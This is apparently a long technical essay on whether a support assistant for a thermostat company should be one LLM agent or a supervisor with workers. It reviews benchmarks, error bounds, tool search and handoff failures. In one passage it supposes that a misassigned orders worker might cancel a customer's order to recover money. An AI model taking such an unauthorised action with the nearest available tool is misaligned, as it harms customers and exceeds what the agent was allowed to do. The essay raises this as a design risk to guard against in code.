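LangChain's follow-up, *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Architectures* (Fu-Hinthorn, 2025), compared three designs on the first 100 retail tasks from τ-bench (tau-bench), a test of agents on customer-service scenarios. It added up to six domains that no task needed, such as a pharmacy, a restaurant and a music service, each with 19 tools and its own instructions. GPT-4o ran as a single agent with all the tools and instructions, as a supervisor with one worker per domain, and as a swarm, in which any agent can hand the conversation to any other.

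With one irrelevant domain, the single agent scored slightly higher than both other designs, but its score dropped sharply with two or more. The swarm scored slightly higher than the supervisor throughout. As the number of domains increased, the single agent used more and more tokens, while token use stayed flat for the other two designs. The supervisor always used more tokens than the swarm.

Fu-Hinthorn attributes most of the supervisor's mistakes to "translation". Only the supervisor could reply to the customer, so it paraphrased what the worker had written and sometimes got it wrong. The first version performed quite poorly. Fu-Hinthorn raised its score by nearly 50% by removing the supervisor's routing messages from the worker's context, giving the supervisor a tool that forwards a worker's reply unchanged, and trying different names for the tools that call workers. These changes concern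 only how messages pass between agents, so a company that tests a hasty first version may reject a design that would have worked.

The thermostat company has 24 tools outside any one domain, which is between the 19 irrelevant tools in the one-domain test and the 38 in the two-domain test. The tests favor the divided designs in one respect, because every test task needed only one worker, whereas the thermostat case needs three. A supervisor also did not help on a benchmark with 16 tools, which is few enough for most models to handle directly.

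### The two-stage choice and its error bound

Dividing 36 tools equally among three workers replaces one choice among 36 tools with a choice among three workers and then a choice among 12 tools. In *EvoDS*, Yang, Ning and colleagues (2026) prove that dividing tools this way lowers an upper limit on the chance of picking the wrong one. In their data-analysis system, also called EvoDS, a manager assigns work to five specialized workers, including one for cleaning data and one for drawing charts.

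The proof treats a choice as a noisy comparison. Every tool has a true usefulness for the task, between 0 and 1, and one tool is best. The model gives each tool a score equal to its usefulness plus a random error, and picks the highest score. The errors are independent of one another and follow the same bell curve with spread σ. If Δ is the difference in usefulness between the best tool and the runner-up, then for a single agent with K tools

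P(wrong tool) ≤ (K − 1) · exp(−Δ² / 4σ²).

The exponential is an upper bound on the chance that a given wrong tool scores above the best one. Multiplying by K − 1 adds up this bound over all the wrong tools.

For a supervisor with N workers, where the right worker has k tools, the limit becomes

P(wrong tool) ≤ (N − 1) · exp(−Δₘ² / 4σₘ²) + (k − 1) · exp(−Δₛ² / 4σₛ²).

The part with N covers the choice of worker, and the part with k covers that worker's choice of tool. Δₘ is the gap in usefulness between the best worker and the next best, where a worker is as useful as its best tool. Δₛ is the gap between the best two tools in the right worker's list. Yang and colleagues assume that no two workers share a tool, that the supervisor's errors are about as large as the single agent's, and that the worker's errors are no larger because the worker reads a more specialized context.

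When the gaps and errors are equal, the comparison depends only on the number of wrong options. The single agent has 35 wrong tools, while the supervisor has two wrong workers and the worker has 11 wrong tools, for a total of 13. If the gap is four times the spread of the errors, the upper limit on the error probability falls from 64% to 24%. The reduction is largest when the groups are of similar size. There is no reduction for tasks that belong to one large group if every other worker has only one tool.

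A system with a lower upper limit on its error can still err more often. For example, a single agent with a limit of 64% may err 5% of the time, while a supervisor system with a limit of 24% may err 20% of the time. The proof also depends heavily on the supervisor judging workers as accurately as a single agent judges tools. In practice, the supervisor reads only a short description of each worker and may not know that the billing worker can see shipping charges. If the supervisor's errors had twice the spread, the limit in the example would rise to 94%, well above the single agent's. The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful, because a vague customer message can mislead the supervisor and the worker in the same way.

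Yang and colleagues measured a small gain when they compared the complete system to a version with a flat architecture, both based on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Test | Tasks | One flat agent | Manager and workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DABench (data analysis) | 257 | 0.900 | 0.911 |
| DA-Code (data science programming) | 500 | 0.337 | 0.355 |
| ScienceAgentBench (scientific research) | 102 | 0.069 | 0.118 |
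| MLE-Dojo (machine learning) | 10 | 0.251 | 0.311 |
| Average of the four scores | | 0.389 | 0.424 |

The average gives the ten machine-learning tasks as much weight as the 500 programming tasks. Weighting by the number of tasks reduces the gain from 3.5 points to about 2. On ScienceAgentBench, the difference is 12 solved tasks instead of seven. The scores measure finished tasks, not tool choices, so they do not directly test the theorem. The workers' separate contexts may also have helped. Yang and colleagues examined 50 failures of the full system on DA-Code and attributed 18% to poor coordination between the agents, a problem a single agent does not have.

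### The thermostat case in numbers

The company can estimate the benefit by measuring how often the single agent chooses the right tool from 36, how often a worker chooses the right one from 12, and how often the supervisor picks the right worker. In an invented example, if the single agent is right 85% of the time and each choice is independent, it chooses correctly on all 12 calls in 0.85¹² = 14% of cases. If the supervisor assigns each of the three parts correctly 97% of the time and the workers choose the right tool 95% of the time, the chance is 0.97³ × 0.95¹² = 49%.

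With the workers at 95%, the supervisor's accuracy q can fall to 64% before this advantage disappears, because the designs are equal when q³ × 0.54 = 0.14. The supervisor makes only three assignments, so it has fewer chances to spoil the case than there are over 12 tool calls. But the break-even accuracy rises quickly if the single agent succeeds more than 14% of the time.

| Single agent's accuracy per call | Cases with 12 right choices | Assignment accuracy the supervisor needs to match it |
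|---|---|---|
| 85% | 14% | 64% |
| 90% | 28% | 81% |
| 93% | 42% | 92% |
| 95% | 54% | 100% |

If the supervisor assigns 97% of tasks to the right worker, the supervisor design has no advantage once the single agent reaches about 94.3% accuracy. Any benefit then depends on a difference of less than one point between choosing from 36 tools and choosing from 12, and current models appear to lose only a few points with long lists.

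These figures are based on every wrong choice being final, but agents often notice a wrong choice and try again. If agents correct 80% of their wrong tool choices, the single agent's effective accuracy rises from 85% to 97%, and it completes 69% of cases. The workers' effective accuracy rises from 95% to 99%, and the supervisor design completes 81% of cases if nobody corrects a wrong assignment. The supervisor design's advantage shrinks from 35 percentage points to 12, and the assignment accuracy at which it disappears rises from 64% to 92%. If the supervisor also corrects 80% of its wrong assignments, its design completes 87% of cases.

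Agents can only recover from a wrong choice if they can detect it. In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which every tool or worker call returns one of four statuses: success, a malformed request, a failed run or a timeout. The supervisor can then correct the format, change the arguments or switch to another tool or worker. They also trained the supervisor on examples of recovery from such failures. However, a call to the wrong tool may still run and return "success". An agent that looks up the wrong order can then look up the right one, but if it refunds the wrong charge, the money has already been sent.

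Clear errors don't guarantee recovery either. *ComplexMCP* found that models often mistook temporary faults for permanent ones and gave up without retrying. A wrong assignment is particularly hard to correct, because a worker without the right tool may use the closest one it has. If the supervisor sends the double charge to the orders worker, that worker might cancel an order to get the money back. The worker's instructions should tell it to report when it has no suitable tool, so the supervisor can choose another worker.

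Reducing the number of choices also helps a single agent. If the company combines each pair of lookups that always occur together into one tool, so that the case takes six calls, the share of cases that the agent at 85% completes without a wrong choice rises from 14% to 38%.

### Tool limits enforced in code

A company can instruct its orders worker not to issue refunds, but the model may disregard the instruction. *Mozi* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the limit in the software instead. Mozi is a drug-discovery system whose supervisor assigns work to research and computation workers. In its strict mode, meant for real use, the software gives each worker only the tools for its role, so the research worker cannot start docking simulations, which calculate how molecules fit a protein and tie up expensive computers. A permissive mode for debugging gives every worker all the tools.

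The thermostat company's software should leave the refund tool out of the orders worker's list and reject the call if the orders worker makes it anyway. This check is necessary because models sometimes name tools they weren't given, as Qi and colleagues found when they gave models no list at all. It also limits the damage from a wrong assignment, since an orders worker that receives the double-charge case cannot pay out money.

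A strict split can leave a worker without information it needs, such as the second shipment that explains the double charge. The company could let several workers read order records but give each tool that changes something to only one worker. This breaks the assumption, in Yang and colleagues' proof, that workers share no tools, but adding one or two lookup tools to a list of 12 should do little harm.

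There is little evidence on how much the filtering itself improves accuracy. Cao and colleagues tested Mozi on 88 drug-discovery tasks against Biomni, an existing biomedical agent, with the same models behind both. With the larger model, Mozi answered 33 of 54 classification questions correctly and Biomni answered 20. With the smaller model, Mozi answered 25 correctly and Biomni 23. The systems differ in many other ways, and Cao and colleagues did not compare Mozi's strict and permissive modes. Filtering by role can still leave a worker with a long list of tools if its role is broad, and they report that the computation worker has extreme difficulty choosing when its list becomes very long. It also tends to repeat a failed call.

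Software can also restrict a single agent's tools. While the agent works on the double charge, the software can offer it only the billing tools and the shared lookups, then change the list when the agent moves to the wifi fault. This gives a single agent the same protection, as long as something reliable decides which part of the case it is working on.

### Loading descriptions only when needed

The main alternative to dividing the tools is to let one agent search for them. In the version described in Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, the developer marks most tools as deferred, and the model at first sees only a search tool and a few others. When it needs another tool, it writes a query, which the software compares with the names, descriptions and arguments of the deferred tools. The software then adds the full descriptions of the matches (up to five by default) to the context, and the model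 calls one of them as usual. Anthropic recommends keeping the three to five most frequently used tools loaded from the start.

In Anthropic's example with more than 50 tools, loading every tool takes about 77,000 tokens before work begins, while searching for tools takes about 8,700. In Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries, search raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 49% to 74% and that of Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%. Opus 4.5 gained much less, and it was more accurate with the full list than Opus 4 was with search. The announcement does not describe the tasks or give the number of tools, and Anthropic sells the feature, so a company using it may not see the same gains on its own cases.

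Anthropic's guide to multi-agent systems treats 15 to 20 tools or more as a sign that one agent may be reaching its limits, but Anthropic advises trying tool search before building several agents. According to its tool search documentation, search is recommended from 10 tools upward, and Claude's accuracy declines beyond 30 to 50. The thermostat company's 36 tools are enough to justify trying search, but they are only at the lower end of the range where Anthropic expects accuracy to decline. Tool search is now usually on by default in Anthropic's software for building agents, and GitHub uses the same method in its command-line programming assistant.

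A search can miss the right tool, much as a coordinator can assign a task to the wrong worker. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) separates the chance that the short list contains the right tool from the chance that the model then picks it. When the list had only one tool, the model always chose correctly if the right tool was there, but it was there only 65% of the time. A list of five gave the best overall result, at 73.3%. If a customer writes that the thermostat "keeps dropping out", the agent may search for "dropping out" and miss a tool called `run_connection_test`. The developer can reduce such misses by using customers' own words in the tool descriptions and starting related tool names with the same prefix, such as `device_`.

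In the thermostat case, if a single agent searches for tools once per domain, finds the right ones 97% of the time and then chooses correctly 95% of the time, it completes 49% of cases without a wrong choice, the same as the supervisor design. It writes 16 outputs, compared with 17 for the supervisor design, and keeps the fact about the two thermostats in its own context. A shorter tool list alone is therefore a weak reason to build workers. However, the tool descriptions it finds stay in its context, so after three searches it may have up to 20 tools there, more than a worker's 12 but far fewer than 36.

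Tool search does not shorten the company's rules for each domain, and such rules caused much of the trouble in LangChain's email assistant. Skills can reduce how much of the rules the agent reads, because it chooses a skill from a short description and only then reads the full instructions. Some companies already deploy single agents with skills. Wrong arguments need a different remedy, and the company could add sample calls to the tool descriptions of a single agent or a worker. In Anthropic's internal tests, this raised accuracy on complicated arguments from 72% to 90%.

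To choose between these options, the company can test individual tool choices without building the whole system. It takes about 1,000 steps from correctly handled cases, gives the model the correct record up to each step, and asks for the next call. It does this with all 36 tools, with the 12 from the right domain, and with a list produced by search. It also has a supervisor assign the parts of the same cases to workers, using only the workers' descriptions. With 1,000 steps, an accuracy near 95% has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. If the model does as well with 36 tools as with 12, the company should leave the list alone. If the model does clearly better with 12 tools but about as well with search, one agent with search is simpler than separate workers. Workers make sense when search keeps missing the right tool in cases the supervisor assigns correctly, when different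 teams maintain the domains, or when the company wants each agent to have strictly separate powers.

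## Deciding whether the task can be divided

A worker with a short context and a short tool list is useful only if it can finish its part without knowing what the other workers have found. The billing worker in the thermostat case cannot, because it needs to know about the second shipment to tell whether the second charge is a mistake. Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team and found that how much this matters varies greatly between kinds of work.

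### Five arrangements on six benchmarks

The teams were a supervisor with three workers, three independent agents whose answers were combined in a last step, three agents that debated with each other, and a hybrid in which a supervisor's workers could also message each other. Kim and colleagues tested them on six benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed scoring method, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that ranged from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Counting the single agent as a fifth arrangement, they tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. Four benchmarks had 45 combinations each, and the other two had 40 because Anthropic had withdrawn Claude Sonnet 3.7 by then.

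| Benchmark | Kind of task | Tools | Single agent | Supervisor | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Questions for a junior financial analyst | 5 | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across many web pages | 3 | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Workbench | Email, calendar and customer records | 16 | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing faults in real software | 7 | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
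| Terminal-Bench | System administration by typed commands | 2 | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 4 | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

The last column gives the change as a share of the single agent's score. In percentage points, the supervisor's gain on finance (28.2) nearly equals its loss on crafting (28.6). Kim and colleagues report overall success rates of 0.463 for the supervisor and 0.466 for the single agent, which equal the averages of Finance Agent, BrowseComp-Plus, Workbench and PlanCraft. Across all six rows, the supervisor averages 43.9% and the single agent 45.5%. Without the finance row, the supervisor trails by 7.5 points.

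Workbench is the closest of the six to a support assistant, since its agents look up customers, send emails and update records with 16 tools. The supervisor made no difference there. Agents that debated each other did slightly better than both the supervised agents and the single agent, at 66.4%.

Kim and colleagues tried to give every arrangement the same budget, with a matched maximum number of steps and an average of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, but the match was loose in practice. The single agent could take at most ten steps and used 7.2 turns on average, while the supervisor system used 27.7. The single agent also had 3.1 times as many successes per 1,000 tokens. Since the two designs succeeded about equally often on average, the supervisor system must have used roughly three times as many tokens to match the single agent.

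### Why finance gained and crafting lost

In PlanCraft, an agent has to make an item from the materials it holds. A single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe (six blocks of diorite in a two-by-three pattern), moving the blocks to the crafting grid and crafting the wall. The supervisor split the same job among three workers, one to research the recipe, one to check the inventory and one to craft. The lookup is a single call and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third worker did anything necessary. The agents also used tokens on messages to each other, which left fewer for reasoning about the task. All four kinds of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on this benchmark.

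In the finance example, the single agent searched the news about a merger, then the company's filings with the US securities regulator, and then went through sources one at a time in turns three to seven without covering enough of them. The supervisor assigned regulation and news to one worker, the filings to another, and the effects on the company's operations to a third, then combined their findings. None of the three workers needed the others' results to start.

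Much of the finance gain came from extra searching rather than supervision. The independent agents, whose answers nobody compared, beat the single agent by 57%. A single agent allowed more than ten steps might have closed part of the gap.

Kim and colleagues tried to express the difference between such tasks as a complexity score from 0 to 1, with coordination expected to hurt above about 0.40. The score doesn't separate the two extremes, Finance Agent (0.407) and PlanCraft (0.419). Both are above the threshold, although Finance Agent had the largest gain. They also calibrated the score against how the teams had performed, so it is a poor guide to a new task. The traces are more useful, because a company can list the steps in its own cases in the same way and see which ones have to wait for others.

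### Fewer errors without more successes

A supervisor reduced several kinds of error. Kim and colleagues sorted the mistakes in their runs into four types. A logical contradiction is a claim that conflicts with another claim or with the agent's own premises. Numerical drift is an accumulated calculation error of more than 5%. Omitted context means that an agent ignored something already established. A coordination failure is a misread message, a conflict over who does what, or a disagreement about the current state of the work.

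| Error type | Single agent | Independent agents | Supervisor | Debating agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical contradiction | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 9.1% | 11.5% |
| Numerical drift | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Omitted context | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 8.3% | 11.2% |
| Coordination failure | none | 0% | 1.8% | 3.2% |

Omitted context falls the most. Kim and colleagues report a 66.8% reduction from the top of the single agent's range, and the reduction from the bottom is still 47%. Numerical drift falls by 12% to 24%, depending on the end of the range. The hybrid team did badly on numerical drift (26.4%) and coordination failures (12.4%), so its extra links between workers created new problems.

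These gains did not raise the average success rate. One reason is that the averages combine finance tasks, where independent findings could be checked against each other, with crafting tasks, where dividing the work hurt results. Another is that a run can avoid all four errors and still fail, for example by running out of steps. The thermostat company therefore needs to count the cases that the assistant never resolved as well as its hallucinations and contradictions.

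### Two measures of error amplification

The study's most quoted numbers are its error amplification figures, 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for a supervisor system. Kim and colleagues gave them in a January 2026 summary on Google's research blog, which defined error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. The technology news site The Decoder took the larger figure to mean that mistakes build up to 17 times as fast among agents that share no information as in a single agent. The later, longer version of the paper separates two measures, and these figures come from the one that does not count wrong results.

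The task-level measure compares how often each design fails:

A(task) = (share of tasks the team fails) / (share of tasks the single agent fails).

The ratio of a team's failure rate to the single agent's can't come near 17.2, because the single agent failed 53.4% of tasks and even a team that failed every task would have a ratio of only 1.87. Kim and colleagues report values of about 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates give 1.18 for independent agents and 1.01 for agents with a supervisor. With a supervisor, the ratio is 0.57 on finance tasks and 1.66 on crafting tasks.

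The trace-level measure uses the tokens in the run records to estimate how much extra work failures between agents cause. It is 1.0 for a single agent, 4.4 for supervisor systems, 5.1 for hybrid teams, 7.8 for debating agents and 17.2 for independent agents, which never communicate. By this estimate, supervisor systems waste much less work than independent agents but still more than a single agent.

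Kim and colleagues then fitted a regression, which estimates how much each of several factors contributes to success while holding the others constant. With model strength, tool count, number of agents and the other coordination measures held constant, error amplification had no detectable effect (p = 0.66, where p is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if there were none). The test was weak, though, because they measured amplification once for each arrangement and used the same number on every benchmark. With only five different values, the regression could hardly distinguish the effect of amplification from that of anything else that differs between the arrangements.

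### The 45% threshold

The same regression is the origin of a popular rule, that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. Let z be the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The estimated effect of adding agents is then proportional to

0.040 − 0.236z.

This is zero at z = 0.17, or a success rate of about 45%. But the 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 estimate is −0.074 to 0.155, so the estimate of the crossing point is very imprecise.

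The 260 results are also not independent, since they come from only six benchmarks. Kim and colleagues tested 19 predictors, some of which would fall below the usual significance threshold of p < 0.05 by chance. They corrected for each problem separately.

| Finding | Uncorrected p | Corrected for six benchmarks | Corrected for 19 predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that one agent does well are also easier for teams | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.018 |
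| Extra agents help less when one agent is already strong | 0.004 | 0.105 | 0.084 |
| Efficiency and the number of tools interact | 0.002 | 0.205 | 0.026 |

Only the first finding passes both corrections. Kim and colleagues think it confirms the threshold, but the threshold depends on the second finding, which passes neither. Their warning that tool-heavy tasks suffer most from coordination is based on the third finding. The benchmark averages give that warning little support for a supervisor, which lost 1.2% with 16 tools and 19.2% with two.

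The equation explains about 37% of the variation in configurations left out of the fit, compared with 36% for an equation that uses only model strength, tool count and the number of agents. The full equation picks the best arrangement for 87% of left-out configurations, but only within benchmarks used to fit it. Kim and colleagues also applied it to three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, and it predicted that the single agent would beat the supervisor, 52.1% to 48.0%. The supervisor won with all three, by three points with GPT-5.2, eight with Gemini 3.0 Pro and 14 with Gemini 3.0 Flash.

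The rule can be checked against the individual results on the two programming benchmarks. These include Gemini 3 Flash as an additional model, which gives 18 pairs of a single agent and a supervisor system. The supervisor did worse in all eight pairs where the single agent scored above 45%. In the nine pairs where the single agent scored below 45%, the supervisor did better in five, equally well in two and worse in two. In the last pair, the single agent scored exactly 45% and the supervisor 10%.

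Part of even this pattern is an artifact. If a single agent has a lucky run on 20 tasks, its score rises and the supervisor's advantage over it shrinks by the same amount. Strong single agents then seem to benefit less from a supervisor even if there is no real connection. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, worked out how large the effect is. Let β be the true slope of the gain against the single agent's ability, and λ the share of the variation in measured scores that reflects real differences in ability. The measured slope then tends toward

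λβ − (1 − λ).

In the 18 pairs, chance probably accounts for about a fifth of the variation, so λ is about 0.8 and the measured slope would be about −0.2 even if β were zero. If a single agent scores 30 points above the average, adding a supervisor would appear to lower its score by about six points through chance alone. This apparent loss is somewhat smaller if the same tasks are hard for both designs.

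A company can still use the rule to decide against a supervisor. If its single agent already resolves most cases, a supervisor is unlikely to raise the success rate, but a single agent's poor performance isn't evidence that a supervisor will help.

### What the study did not vary

Every arrangement had the same tools, and the workers differed only in their instructions and, in a few runs, their model size. The study therefore doesn't test whether dividing 36 tools among three workers reduces wrong tool calls, and its warning about tool-heavy tasks is not evidence against such a split.

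The tasks were also short. An agent that writes about 4,800 tokens will seldom fill its context with old results, so separate contexts had little chance to help. Newer models have since replaced all nine in the main experiment. The two programming benchmarks had only 20 tasks per combination, so each score is uncertain by about 20 points in either direction. Every model received the same instructions, which were not tuned for any of them.

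In a smaller experiment on BrowseComp-Plus, Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in one supervisor system. Mixed systems scored 12.6 points lower on average than systems using only the stronger model. Where they tried a pair of models in both arrangements, the system scored two to five points higher with the strong model as worker and the weak one as supervisor. With 100 tasks this difference could be chance, but it is some evidence against the common plan of saving money by using weaker models as workers.

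### The rule in conversations with customers

None of the six benchmarks includes a customer. Customers give facts one at a time, change their requests and sometimes ask for things the company forbids. Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule with a customer played by GPT-5.2, using airline, retail and telecom cases from τ²-bench, a successor to the τ-bench customer-service test. In their supervisor system, one agent planned and wrote to the customer, a database agent made all the tool calls, and an advisor answered questions about the company's rules. All three used the same model as the single agent.

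Thirteen combinations of model and domain passed the technical checks, with 150 conversations per design in each. The supervisor system scored lower than the single agent in 12 of them and tied in one, with an average loss of 30.5 points. In ten combinations the single agent scored clearly above 45%, where the rule predicts a loss from adding a supervisor. In two it scored clearly below 45%, where the rule predicts a gain, but the supervisor system did worse there too. On telecom cases, the single agent scored 32.7% and the supervisor system 19.3% with GPT-5 nano, and the scores were 34.0% and 12.0% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

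The supervisor system's token limit was about four times what a fairly long single-agent conversation used, and 666 of its 1,950 conversations ended because they reached it. Yang and Shi removed the limit for the three combinations with the weakest single agents. The supervisor system then tied in two and lost in the third, and one of the ties took 5.5 times the single agent's tokens. The kinds of failure had also changed. Wrong changes to the database fell from 55 to 43, a difference that could be due to chance, while failures to make a necessary change rose from 126 to 268. Other failures fell from 407 to 205.

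Yang and Shi acknowledge that their planning agent never saw descriptions of the database agent's tools. The planner gave 2,744 orders to change something. The database agent carried out only 25% of them exactly as written, and 13% named a tool that does not exist. When Yang and Shi showed the planner the descriptions in a small trial, 13 of 18 orders went through as written, but they did not repeat the whole experiment. Their result therefore applies to a supervisor that dictates individual tool calls without seeing the tools. The thermostat company's supervisor would hand over a whole part of the case in plain words and would not need to name any tool.

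To test whether the planning routine caused the loss, Yang and Shi had one agent plan and review every step in a single context, with the same token limit. On the telecom cases with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, this agent scored 36.0%, compared with 34.0% for the ordinary single agent and 12.0% for the supervisor system. The loss there therefore came from dividing the work or hiding the tool descriptions, not from planning. Results also depended on which model simulated the customer. With GPT-4.1 in that role, the supervisor system led by ten points in the combination where the two systems had tied. Yang and Shi also review other 2026 comparisons with fixed budgets, in which the single agent often did as well or better.

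### Teams of thousands

Much larger teams have succeeded at some tasks. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to find a singularity, a point where speeds become infinite, in the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Willison quotes OpenAI's figures for the run: about 88 hours, 2.7 million messages and 130 billion output tokens. If all 10,000 agents worked on this problem throughout, each wrote about 13 million tokens on average, more than 2,000 times the token budget of a whole team in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

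OpenAI's agents explored different approaches to the Navier-Stokes problem, exchanged intermediate findings and used the programming agent Codex to merge promising ideas, according to MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI Says AI System Solved Navier-Stokes Problem After 88 Hours*. Mathematicians at OpenAI directed the work. This looks more like a large group of peers with a shared process for combining results than a supervisor assigning each worker one part of a plan.

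A search for a proof suits a large team because only one attempt has to succeed. If each attempt has a chance p of working and the attempts are independent, at least one of n attempts works with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in a thousand, at least one of 5,000 attempts succeeds 99% of the time. In the thermostat case, all three parts have to be right, so each additional part lowers the chance of success. A successful proof is also easier to recognize reliably, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in the language Lean, while no program can check in the same way whether a customer should get a refund. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean.

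Copies of one model tend to fail in the same ways, which undermines the formula's assumption that agents fail independently. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* reports that adding identical agents soon stops helping, and that two agents with different models, instructions or tools can match or beat 16 identical ones. Thousands of agents therefore help most when they pursue different ideas.

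Software is harder to divide because its parts have to fit together. The programming-tool company Cursor had a swarm of agents build a web browser over a week without human intervention. Its chief executive said the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that, in smaller tests, today's best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share a job, though those pairs worked as peers without a supervisor.

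With a limited budget, large teams soon stop being practical. Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents, roughly as

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724.

For ten agents this gives about 157 turns, compared with 7.2 for the single agent. In tests of up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from having more than five in a supervisor system. A support company that pays for every case is in this position, so the useful question for it is where to divide a case between two or three agents.

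### Dividing by what each part needs to know

Anthropic advises grouping work by the information it requires instead of by the type of work. In software, for example, teams often create separate planner, programmer, tester and reviewer agents. In one experiment, agents divided this way spent more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. The tester doesn't know why the programmer made a choice, and the reviewer hasn't seen which alternatives failed. Anthropic recommends that the agent that builds a feature also test it. Separate agents can research different markets or build components that have an agreed interface between them.

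The experiments fit this rule. Each finance worker had its own sources, whereas each crafting worker had one phase of a single small job. Yang and Shi's system divided the work by function among a planning agent, a database agent and a rules agent, so a single refund could involve all three. Their results are evidence against dividing a case by function, but they don't show whether separate parts of a case can go to separate workers.

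The thermostat company can begin by listing what an agent must know to finish each part of the case.

| Part of the case | What the agent must know |
|---|---|
| Missing parcel | The order, its shipments, the carrier's tracking, the delivery address |
| Double charge | The invoices, the payments, the order, its shipments |
| Wifi fault | The device's serial number, its connection logs, what the customer has already tried |

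The parcel and the double charge both depend on the order and its shipments, so one agent should handle both, even though the company has separate departments for orders and billing. The wifi fault has little to do with them, except that a customer who will receive a replacement thermostat tomorrow may not want to repair the old one. The delivery date is a small, predictable fact that fits easily into a brief or the final reply. The full shipping history is harder to pass between agents, because nobody knows in advance which detail will matter.

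Two parts hardly need a separate supervisor. One agent can handle the order and the payment, talk to the customer, and call a device worker to diagnose faults. Anthropic considers a separate context most effective when a subtask produces more than 1,000 tokens, most of them are irrelevant to the main task, and it is clear what the worker should extract. Connection logs meet these conditions because they are long and the main agent needs only the cause of the fault and the next step for the customer.

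This arrangement gives the main agent all 24 order and billing tools, including the refund tool that the orders worker would not have had. Tool search can shorten the list. To protect against hasty refunds, the software can reject any refund call until the agent has opened the order's shipment record.

The company can check the grouping against its old cases. For each of 200 cases, someone marks every point where the right action in one domain depended on a fact from another. Suppose orders and billing depended on each other in 60 cases, and the device domain depended on either of them in eight. If a report between agents leaves out the necessary fact one time in five, separating orders from billing would cause errors in 12 cases, or 6%, while separating the device work would cause errors in one or two. The 6% loss would outweigh a two-point gain from shorter contexts and cancel most of a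 seven-point gain.

If only one agent needs the other's results, the company can keep them separate and run them in order, with billing starting once the orders worker has reported the shipments, but it loses the time saved by working in parallel. If each agent may need to go back to the other for more information, for instance when an unexpected invoice leads to another shipment, a single agent is the better choice.

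Some cases can't be divided at the start because the customer has not yet explained them. Yang and Shi see this as one reason coordination has greater drawbacks in conversations than on benchmarks without a customer. The message "it's doing it again" could be about a charge, a delivery or a fault. The agent that talks to the customer should find out which it is, and which order or device is involved, before handing anything to a worker.

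## Instructing workers and getting their results back

The thermostat company now has one agent, the supervisor, that handles the order and the payment, talks to the customer, and calls a device worker about the wifi fault. The worker receives only the supervisor's brief, and the supervisor gets back only the worker's report. If either text leaves out a fact the other agent needs, that agent has to look it up or guess, and models often guess.

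### What supervisors add and leave out

*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent that searched the web with a supervisor that had to send each question to a worker with the same search tools. Each request asked for several independent facts, such as the release years of five books, so it was easy to divide. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and two open models. On facts from before the models' training ended, both designs averaged 77%. On newer facts, the single agent scored 75% and the supervisor and workers scored 66%, although the workers together could make up to twice as many searches as the single agent.

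One cause was that the supervisors added details to requests that gave only titles. One title was *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5 told its worker to find the release year of Lord Huron's song of the same name. The worker correctly answered 2015 for the song, but the request was about the novel. When GPT-5 specified what kind of work a recent title was, it was right in only 4% to 6% of cases as a supervisor, compared with 63% when it wrote its own searches as a single agent. A support case resembles these recent titles, because no model learned the customer's orders and devices in training.

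Supervisors also miss problems that workers run into. When a web page blocked access, the single agent got 73% of the affected items right, compared with 54% for the supervisor design. The worker saw the block but often did not mention it, so the supervisor sometimes sent another request that failed for the same reason. Telling workers to report such failures helped only a little.

In other cases the supervisor has a fact but doesn't pass it on. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can build working AI agents, and its supervisor hands the programming to a worker. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), a failure occurred because the supervisor left a detail it had out of every brief. In one build the missing detail was the name of a data field, so the worker's code tried other names. Among builds for compliance review, those with such an omission scored 0.18 on average, and the rest scored 0.44.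 The true rate of omissions is probably higher, because if the supervisor supplied a detail only after the worker had written the code, the failure counts as the worker's error.

Rules can also become weaker when one agent passes them to another. "Do not refund until the warehouse confirms" may reach the next agent as "check with the warehouse if possible". *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested handoffs that mentioned a plan or a deadline before the restriction. A model that audited them found that the restriction had lost force in 28.3% of 120 cases, compared with none of 120 handoffs that stated the restriction directly.

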